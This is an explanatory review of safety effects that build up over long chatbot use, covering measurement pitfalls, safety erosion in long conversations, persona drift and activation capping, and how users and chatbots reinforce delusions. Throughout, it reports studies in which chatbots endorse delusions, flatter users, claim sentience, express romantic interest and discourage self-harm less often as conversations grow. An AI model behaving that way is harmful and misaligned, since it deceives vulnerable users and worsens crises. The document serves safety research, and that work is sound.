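# Safety effects of AI that build up over months of use

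## Why some safety effects do not show in a single experiment

A slow effect of artificial intelligence (AI) is a change in a model, a user or a society that appears or grows only with repeated or prolonged use. For example, one user of a chatbot (a program that converses using a language model) might mention dark thoughts ten times in a single conversation, while another mentions them once a week for ten weeks. Both produce roughly the same amount of text, but the risks differ because the first user may just be curious, while the second may have a lasting psychological problem. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to argue that research on chatbots should follow users over time. A model that measures time by the volume of text cannot tell the two cases apart, and neither can a researcher who looks at only one conversation.

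Mitchell and colleagues define a session as an uninterrupted period in which a user converses with a chatbot. Most conversation datasets that researchers use consist of single sessions, so researchers do not see the gaps between sessions or what happens to the user during them.

Slow effects are not always harmful. People often seek advice because they want to change, and becoming more confident over three months of use is also a slow effect. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) therefore ask researchers to specify which outcome would count as bad. They also warn that finding no unacceptable replies in a sample of a system's output does not show that the system is safe for sustained use.

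### Why an effect can be slow

An hour-long test can miss a harm for three reasons. The harm may build up from small influences, it may require a rare combination of user and situation, or it may become possible only after the person or the system has changed. Each problem has a different remedy.

Even before chatbots, small yearly declines in how much people talk added up to a large one. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer's analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried audio recorders. The number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, a result Pfeifer at first thought was a mistake. Hardly anyone would notice a drop of about 2% a year, but it came to 28% over the whole period.

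An hour-long test could in principle detect an influence of this kind, since some of it is present in the first hour, but that part may be too small to detect in practice. Researchers often express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If chatbot users average 52 points on a loneliness scale, non-users average 50 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.2, which is small by convention. An experiment needs about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Suppose the effect builds up evenly over ten sessions, so that one session contributes a d of 0.02. Because the required number of people is proportional to 1/d², a one-session experiment needs about 40,000 per group. A null result from a single-session experiment with a hundred volunteers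 is therefore almost no evidence against such an influence.

Some harms occur only when a vulnerable user gets a bad reply at a bad moment, and a single experiment can easily miss such a rare combination. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so a failure can be absent from the test and still occur daily in use. The users at greatest risk are also rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. A researcher who observed 1,000 typical users for a week would have about an even chance of seeing no one with possible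 signs of psychosis or mania.

A single experiment can miss some safety effects because one user passes through many situations over months of use. Someone who asks about spreadsheets in January may talk to the same assistant about a bereavement in September. Testers could run a longer experiment, but it may be better to seek out the difficult cases directly. OpenAI does this with evaluations made up of conversations that are especially likely to produce bad replies. Because of this selection, the failure rates in those evaluations do not describe ordinary use.

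Some safety effects appear only after the user has changed, so a single short experiment will miss them even with a larger sample or harder questions. People don't lose a professional skill by using an assistant for an hour, for example. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of risks in joint work between people and AI, lists the loss of skills, the loss of professional identity and changes in trust among the risks that may emerge only after months or years. Li and colleagues note that a request for personal information can become more persuasive once trust has developed, so one that fails in the first week may succeed in the tenth. Beginners also behave differently from experienced users, and an experiment that gives each person an hour measures only beginners, however many people take part. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction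 Studies of AI Systems*, list early excitement, a learning phase and later changes in habits among the things that one-off studies miss.

Systems can change too. For example, a chatbot's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. To test for an effect that appears only after a person or system has changed, testers have to start after that change. They can recruit people who have used a system for a year, or run a replay test, in which they give a model a recorded conversation history and score its next reply.

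*Affective AI Safety* (2026), which classifies the emotional harms of AI, goes further and treats long-term harms as different in kind from those of a single reply or conversation. It argues that the timescale determines what counts as a harm and whether the person can perceive it. That seems right when the harm occurs only after the person has changed. It is less convincing when harm accumulates, because the long-term harm may simply be the sum of many short-term ones. Several of these reasons can also apply to the same case. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or affirm the user when this is not warranted, might do little harm in one reply, more to a person in crisis, and still more to someone who has stopped asking friends for their opinion.

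### Where the change happens

Change can occur in the model's behaviour, in the user or in wider society. Drift is a gradual change in a model's behaviour from how it behaved at the start. It can happen without the model learning, because the model's context (the text it can see when it writes its next reply) can change while its parameters (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same. Many products also have a memory, which stores information from one session for use in later ones. The memory can keep mistaken assumptions about a user as well as useful preferences.

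Mitchell and colleagues give the fullest classification of changes in users. They sort ten effects into four groups and explain why each takes time to develop.

| Group | Effects | Why they take time |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Attachment to the chatbot as if to a person; emotional dependence that hinders human relationships | Memory makes replies more personal; social habits shift only under sustained use |
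| Cognitive | Loss of skills that users hand over to AI; trust that exceeds the system's competence | Skills fade without practice; deference grows with habit |
| Epistemic | Reinforced delusions; converging opinions; persuasion across many sessions; shifts in goals and values | Accumulated context raises the risk; small shifts compound; the pressure in each session is too slight for detectors |
| Clinical | New or worsened mental health problems; compulsive use | Escalation is visible only across a series of sessions |

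Some of these effects have precedents in older technology. Mitchell and colleagues cite satellite navigation, which can weaken people's sense of direction. They expect larger risks from chatbots because chatbots adapt to the user, have memory, and encourage people to treat them as human.

The classification mostly covers effects on individuals, though. At the level of society, it includes the convergence of political and moral opinions across a population, and the model appears mainly as a cause. Li and colleagues add an effect that no individual user would notice. If an institution relies on similar AI recommendations in repeated decisions, a slight bias can become a pattern across thousands of people.

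Changes in these three places also affect one another, which makes their causes hard to identify. Li and colleagues observe that if a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to the assistant, or both may be true.

### Where the evidence comes from

Mitchell and colleagues compare controlled trials, field studies and simulations as ways of gathering evidence. Field studies are worth splitting into providers' records and repeated surveys of the same people, because the two have different weaknesses.

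A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Trials provide the best evidence on causes, but they usually last weeks, and participants who know that researchers are reading their conversations may not behave as they would at home.

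A panel study asks the same people the same questions at several points in time. It can show which of two changes came first over a year of ordinary life, but it cannot rule out that something else caused both. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months and urge caution about their exploratory results. Panels also lose participants before the study ends, which is called attrition. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that of the 2,149 people who answered at least one of Folk and Dunn's four surveys, 979 answered all of them.

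Deployment telemetry consists of records of real use that a provider collects and analyses, usually with automated classifiers. OpenAI's weekly percentages come from such records, and no trial or panel of ordinary size could produce them. Telemetry covers natural behaviour on a very large scale, including rare cases, but it records only what happens in the conversation. It does not show, for example, whether the user later called a friend. Outside researchers can seldom check it because providers own most of the data.

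Simulated users are language models instructed to play a person in conversation with the system under test. They let researchers study how dangerous situations develop without exposing anyone to them. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, found that short tests underestimated the risks to young users and that their estimate became stable only after 140 turns of conversation. However, a simulation cannot establish that a human being would have changed in the same way. Li and colleagues insist that simulated distress or dependence is not evidence of distress or dependence in people. They still do not call for human studies of every product, since long studies are costly and a tool for one narrow task needs less evidence than a permanent personal adviser.

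### How a trend can mislead

A difference between people can point in the opposite direction from a change within one person. *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* (2016) illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Hamaker. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow typists, but a typist who is made to speed up makes more errors. A survey at one point in time measures only the difference between people, so it could find that lonely people use chatbots more than others do even if chatbots make nobody lonelier.

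Surveying the same people repeatedly does not automatically separate differences between people from changes within a person. The standard method predicts each score from the previous round's scores. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) explains the criticism that this method's results mix the two. A newer method splits each score into the group's average at that time, the person's stable difference from that average, and a temporary departure from the person's usual level. Researchers can then test whether people become lonelier than usual after using a chatbot more than usual. Even a clear link would not prove that chatbot use causes loneliness, because something else that changes over time, such as illness, could explain both.

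A population average can also change because people join or leave, which is called a composition effect. Suppose five people send 10 messages a day and five send 50, for an average of 30. If four of the light users leave, the average rises to 43, although everyone who remains behaves as before. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to expect this in practice. The study surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after about a year. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the service, and people who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to have stayed. A provider that compared average use in the two years could mistake the departure of casual users for growing attachment.

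The instrument of measurement can produce a false trend as well. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so researchers use a model judge, a language model that scores or labels the text of another model or of a user. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe its errors with two numbers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of true cases that the judge flags. Specificity, q₀, is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is θ, the expected share of flagged cases is

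p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 90 of them, along with 9,999 harmless ones. The flagged share is about 1%, a hundred times the true rate of 0.01%. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for rare diseases, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Lee and colleagues correct for this by having humans label a sample, using it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and solving the equation for θ. When harms are rare, a small error in these estimates can distort the corrected rate. In this example, if the judge's specificity is 99.1% and the researcher assumes 99%, the corrected rate is below zero.

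Comparing models is also difficult because a judge may make different errors on each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and only 0.09 when grading another's. A correction that assumed equal errors could make the better model look worse. The same can happen over time if a provider replaces its chatbot in June and compares March with September. Providers also revise the judges and their instructions, and OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

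## How a chatbot's safety behaviour changes as a conversation grows

In February 2023 Microsoft limited conversations with its new Bing chatbot to five exchanges, and each user to 50 exchanges a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long chats could confuse the model, so users who reached the five-exchange limit had to clear its context and start again. Most people found what they wanted within five exchanges, according to the company's data. Within days Microsoft raised the limits to six exchanges per conversation and 60 per day, as Comeau reported in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (2023).

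OpenAI acknowledged a more serious version of the problem in August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. It warned in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. Ordinary tests would rarely catch this. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that tests with several turns of conversation often use five, while harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

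### Why the same model replies differently

A model with fixed parameters computes a probability for each possible next word from its whole context. At message 400, that context contains 399 earlier messages, so the model can answer the same user message differently than it did at message 4.

Providers usually place their instructions at the start of the context, and these become a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. If the instructions take up 500 words and each message takes up 100, the instructions make up more than half of the text at message 4 and about 1% at message 400. Their influence need not fall that far, because models do not give every word equal weight, but it does seem to fall. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models strayed from an assigned character within a few turns because they gave less attention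 to the instructions that described it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that work on their own for long periods. These models retained instructions less well on long runs, and training them to retain instructions kept their behaviour acceptable for longer.

Much of a chatbot's safety behaviour comes from its training rather than from instructions in the context. This behaviour can weaken as a conversation grows because the model continues the pattern of its own earlier replies. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and characters in documents tend to keep behaving as they did earlier. If a chatbot has already written forty love letters, the most likely next message is another one.

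*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it replies. A user wanted to travel the world and encourage people to honour their AI's autonomy. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should avoid misleading claims to be sentient, but also that the romantic role-play was already established and it should stay in character. In its reply, it called the journey the mission it was born for. Written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why a model acts as it does, but here it at least fits the explanation.

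The change is also visible inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues found that in some conversations the activations move away from the values typical of the trained assistant character. Since activations depend on the text, this shift may be how the accumulated text affects the reply, and is probably not a separate cause.

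### Replaying real conversations

Moore and colleagues built their test from the chat transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to chatbot use. The transcripts contain 391,562 messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about nine in ten of the chatbot messages, and GPT-5 wrote the rest.

The researchers cut the transcripts into passages of up to 20 messages and looked for 16 kinds of chatbot behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest or discouraging self-harm. For each behaviour, they kept up to 50 passages that showed it clearly and made sense without the earlier conversation. This gave them 589 different histories with 12,591 messages in all, and they used some histories for more than one behaviour.

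They then ran a replay test. For each user message in a passage, the tested model receives the original conversation up to and including that message and writes a reply. A model judge, GPT-5.1, scores the reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question, and a cutoff turns the score into a yes or a no. The researchers then discard the reply, so the conversation history for the next message contains only the original chatbot's replies. Every model therefore faces the same situations, all written by real people, and nobody is exposed to a dangerous reply.

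The table shows the percentage of replies with three of the behaviours. The first row describes the chatbots that the 18 people actually used.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
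| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, but newer models were not always safer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 61.9% of its replies, compared with 47.7% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Moore and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length only on GPT-5.4. They put up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each passage and left the passage itself unchanged. In passages where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies without the extra messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them. With the extra messages, it also showed more delusional behaviour and discouraged violence less often.

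These failures are omissions, and none of GPT-5.4's replies in the standard passages facilitated self-harm. The percentages count every reply in a passage, including replies to messages that may not mention suicide, so even an ideal chatbot might not score zero. The evidence for the increase is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because the passages on discouraging self-harm came from only six people's conversations. Not every passage has 350 messages before it, so the two percentages cover partly different passages, and that difference could explain some of the increase.

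A longer history also contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. Moore and colleagues tried to separate this from length with a regression:

y = α + β₁(N/100) + β₂(p/0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, N is the number of extra messages, p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that show the same behaviour, and ε is everything else. β₁ is the effect of 100 more messages when p stays the same.

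By this estimate, 100 more messages increased relationship behaviours, such as romantic interest, by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviours by about 4, and reduced the discouragement of harm by about 4. The effects on sycophancy and on facilitating harm were not distinguishable from zero. Four points per 100 messages comes to 14 points over 350 messages, close to the 11-point change for self-harm.

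So the model does more than copy one bad habit from its earlier replies. But β₁ does not isolate the effect of length, because the regression leaves out everything else in the extra messages, including what the user wrote, the story the user and the model had built up together, and any of the other 15 behaviours. An experiment that added 350 messages about cookery could show how much of β₁ is due to length alone.

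The replay method is also limited because the tested model's replies never enter the conversation, so the test cannot show whether GPT-5.4 would have reached such a situation on its own. It might have steered the user elsewhere at message 20, or it might have made small concessions whose buildup the test cannot detect.

The researchers also selected passages in which a chatbot had behaved badly, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but when it answered the same messages again, delusional behaviour fell from 86.2% to 50.3%. Some drop is expected when researchers select a model's worst replies and then let it try again. Moore and colleagues suggest that the replay may also lack features of the original product, such as its instructions and its memory of other conversations. If so, the test could underestimate the problem in real products.

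The judge, GPT-5.1, is only moderately reliable. In earlier checks it agreed with the majority of human labellers on about 80% of items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If the judge makes the same errors at every conversation length, they make the measured effect smaller than the true one but cannot create a false one. However, the judge also reads the preceding messages, so its accuracy could change as they accumulate.

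### Moving away from the assistant character

Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant character inside three models whose activations anyone can inspect: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and to answer 240 questions as each character under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 replies per character. They discarded replies in which the model had not taken on the role, and averaged the activations over the rest to get one list of numbers per character. They also averaged the activations over the model's ordinary replies.

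The Assistant Axis is a direction in the space of a model's activations, calculated as the average for the ordinary assistant minus the average for the characters. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character. Lu and colleagues also ran a standard analysis to find the main way the characters differ from one another. This gave a similar direction in all three models, with evaluators and consultants near one end and bards and ghosts near the other.

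Shifting a model's activations along this direction also changes its behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations towards the assistant end, the models gave fewer harmful replies to prompts that asked them to play a harmful character. When they pushed the other way, the models became more likely to stop identifying as AI. For example, Qwen, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

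Lu and colleagues then had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each subject. The three models being tested stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

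The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. These measurements do not fit well with a slow slide in which each reply starts where the last one ended. Models can also move back. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal inside information, but it had returned to its usual range after several requests for practical explanations. It then refused the next harmful request about half of the time.

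A long conversation may therefore be risky mainly because people write different things at message 400 than at message 4. The chatbot can still contribute to the risk, since what people write depends partly on its earlier replies.

Lu and colleagues opened each conversation by having Qwen play a role for one exchange, then asked it a harmful question, using 2,750 openings and 440 questions. The further the opening had moved Qwen from its assistant character, the more often it gave a harmful answer, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Leaving the assistant character is not harmful in itself, since the demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

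The researchers also tested a remedy called activation capping, which prevents the model from moving too far from the assistant. In each chosen layer it replaces the activations h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 10, the formula moves activations at position 6 towards the assistant by 4 units and leaves activations at position 12 unchanged. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the assistant's average position and applied the formula in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

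Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers measured this reduction on 1,100 prompts that ask the model to play a harmful character, not on long conversations. They also used these prompts to choose the best settings, so the reduction could be smaller on new prompts.

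The evidence on drift within a conversation consists of a few case studies. In one, a simulated user told Llama about wanting to leave the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. With capping, Llama responded to the message as a sign of serious distress. Providers could apply capping to their own models, but none of the three models tested was among the most capable of its time, and none used step-by-step reasoning in the experiments. The distressed users were also simulated.

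### Early drift in long coding sessions

If a model's behaviour changed only because of the subject matter, a model used all day for programming would hardly change. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 real sessions with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Most of the sessions were software work, and the longest had 2,484 user messages.

At several points in each session, the researchers copied the context and used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the rest of the session. A model judge scored the answer from 0 to 3, with 3 for a typical assistant's answer ("I don't have preferences") and 0 for naming a favourite. As a control, the model answered the same question after filler text of the same length. The drift gap is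 the score after filler minus the score after the real session, so it excludes the effect of length alone.

Ding and colleagues gave one session of 1,242 user messages to 23 models. The gap was at least 0.3 points in 17 of them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83 points, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. Claude had produced the session, so for most of the models the experiment shows how they respond to another model's text, not how they drift in their own.

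Across the full set of sessions, the gap was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way in, and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect, so the cause seems to be technical work in general rather than the particular history between one user and one model.

Summarising the context did not help either. Programming agents replace older messages with a summary when a session becomes too long, but over 169 such events the average gap changed by only 0.03 points. This would be expected if almost any stretch of real work can produce the effect, since plenty of work remains in the agent's context after the summary.

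A single reminder worked much better. It told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and included an example of a correctly formatted answer. Nearly all of the models then scored close to the maximum, but this is limited evidence because the reminder contains the answer to a question about preferences. A placebo with the same structure but no mention of the assistant character was just as good at getting models to follow formatting rules again. The interruption and the example may therefore matter more than the reminder's statement about identity.

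These results are about tone, not safety, and the size of the change in tone is uncertain. For the main model in the full set of sessions, the average gap was 0.165 points with the usual judge, but when Ding and colleagues used judges from five model families, some judges' scores showed a gap in the opposite direction. The scores were more consistent on which models drift most, and the drift also appeared in simple counts of hedging and expressive phrases, which need no judge. After a real session, some models also broke a formatting rule more often or wrote much longer answers.

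### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift generally settles at a stable level. They compared three older open models with GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that keeps to its goal. At each turn, they measured the divergence between each model's probabilities for possible next words and GPT-4.1's, with 0 meaning the probabilities were identical. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user asked for a more and more casual one. In another, they played customers who wanted to buy something or change a flight.

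Divergence went up and down but did not keep growing. To describe this, Dongre and colleagues fitted the equation

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise.

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above D* = −a/b and rise when it is below. For the smaller Llama model, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* was about 20.4.

Dongre and colleagues take the negative b as a sign that something pulls the model back, but b would also be negative if nothing did. If each turn's divergence is a random draw around a fixed average, a lower value will usually follow a high one, just as a cooler day usually follows an unusually hot one. In that case b is −1, and for the larger Llama model it was −1.05. The results suggest that divergence settles at a stable level over the turns they cover, but they don't show that a model would recover from a large departure.

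Reminders of the goal had mixed effects. When the models played customers, reminders reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and a model judge rated the replies better. The estimated stable level of divergence fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one.

The conversations lasted only about ten turns, and none of the tasks tested safety. A flat curve over ten turns is weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave at message 400. These results also do not really contradict the increase that Moore and colleagues found. Programmers and customers who want to change a flight send much the same kind of message throughout a conversation, whereas the messages of a person who is becoming more deluded or desperate change as it goes on.

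Even when drift stops, it can stop far from where it began. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies at first resembled those of other models. By the end, each model had its own characteristic way of talking, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call such an endpoint an attractor state. When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily.

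The best-known attractor state is the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic described in 2025. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in symbols and very few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy responded with slightly more enthusiasm than the other had shown. The conversations were stable by the end, but the model was no longer behaving as it had at the start. They also had no human participant who might have objected or ended the conversation.

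### What is known about newer models

Providers have made progress on this problem since 2025. In October of that year, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with the help of more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. It also published a test that used conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. Morrin and colleagues report that in this test the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version was more stable. They note that Anthropic published a multi-turn test two months later but gave only overall scores, which don't show whether replies get worse as a conversation grows.

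OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes for cases where risk emerges gradually, including safety summaries that carry over between conversations. According to NeuronFeed, safe replies in long single conversations improved in the company's tests by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures do not show how many unsafe replies remain, because a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

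Independent evidence on newer models is mostly about tone. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues extended their coding test to several of them. Claude Opus 5 had a drift gap of 1.20 points, larger than any of the original 23 models, while GPT-6 had almost no drift and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. So drift in tone has not disappeared as models have become more capable, but a very capable model can avoid it. The coding test doesn't measure whether Opus 5 also becomes less careful with a suicidal user after 350 messages. Moore and colleagues' experiment could test this, but they ran the part on conversation length only with GPT-5.4.

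## How a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs

A replay test keeps the user's messages fixed, so it cannot show how a chatbot's replies change what the user writes next. For example, a user might suggest that a news story contains a hidden message for them. If the chatbot agrees and adds a detail, the user may become more certain and state the idea more strongly in the next message. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this loop bidirectional belief amplification. They compare it to folie à deux, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) accept the comparison only as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs of its own.

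Dohnány and colleagues showed the loop in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. However, the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) also found that delusion-related language increased in simulated users, but only in those modelled on people who had already written about such experiences.

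A user's messages can influence the chatbot's, the chatbot's can influence the user's, and each side's messages can influence its own later ones. For example, a person may grow more convinced of an idea by repeating it, and a chatbot tends to continue the pattern of its earlier replies. To compare these four effects, researchers need long records of real conversations that went wrong.

### Nineteen donated chat logs

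For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people. Some had responded to a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such people, or through journalists who had investigated their stories. The logs contain 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. *DelusionEval* later drew its test passages from the same logs.

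About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so they had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well.

The researchers wrote 28 descriptions of things a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming to be sentient or expressing suicidal thoughts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each message fitted each description, using the three previous messages as context. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.57). The human raters agreed with one another to about the same degree.

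More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

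Moore and colleagues also tested which messages predict longer conversations, using a regression on the logarithm of the number of messages remaining and controlling for each message's position in the conversation. Conversations continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Claims of grand significance and false claims about the chatbot's abilities also predicted longer conversations, though the judge agreed with humans about the latter barely more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.08).

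The regression shows that romance and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations, but not that they keep people talking. It controls for a message's relative position in the conversation, and a message halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 still to come, while one halfway through a conversation of ten has five. The regression therefore essentially compares long conversations with short ones. Romance and claims of sentience may prolong conversations, or people who talk to a chatbot for hours may be more likely to fall in love with it.

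### How long one delusional message matters

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, estimated the strength of each path using chat logs from 19 people, collected through the same support group and media contacts. They used a model to label each of 390,447 messages as endorsing a delusion or not. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing one.

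The model treats each delusional message as an impulse whose influence then fades. For each path, a running total z keeps track of the influence that remains:

zₜ = e^(−λ)(zₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

Here t counts messages from the speaker whose behaviour the model predicts. On paths between the two speakers, uₜ is the number of delusional messages the other speaker has sent since this speaker's previous message. On paths from a speaker to itself, uₜ is 1 if that speaker's previous message was delusional and 0 otherwise. Influence decays at rate λ, so its half-life is ln(2)/λ turns.

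The running totals then change the chance that the next message is delusional. For a chatbot, the equation is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where p is the probability of a delusional reply, z₁ is the influence remaining from the user's messages and z₂ is the influence remaining from the chatbot's own. The left side is the log-odds of a delusional reply, which is 0 when p is 50% and negative when p is lower. The baseline α applies when no influence remains, and each β gives the strength of a path. A matching equation predicts the user's messages.

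The table gives the average estimates for the 19 people. The fourth column, calculated from the first two numbers in each row, shows how much one delusional message raises the log-odds that the next message on that path is also delusional.

| Path | Strength β | Decay λ | Effect on next message | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 1.25 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
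| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

A user's effect on the chatbot's next message is a little more than twice as large as the chatbot's effect on the user's next message. The strengths alone (5.68 against 1.25) make the difference look more than fourfold, but both influences decay once before they have any effect, and the user's decays faster. By the third message, the chatbot's effect on the user is the larger of the two.

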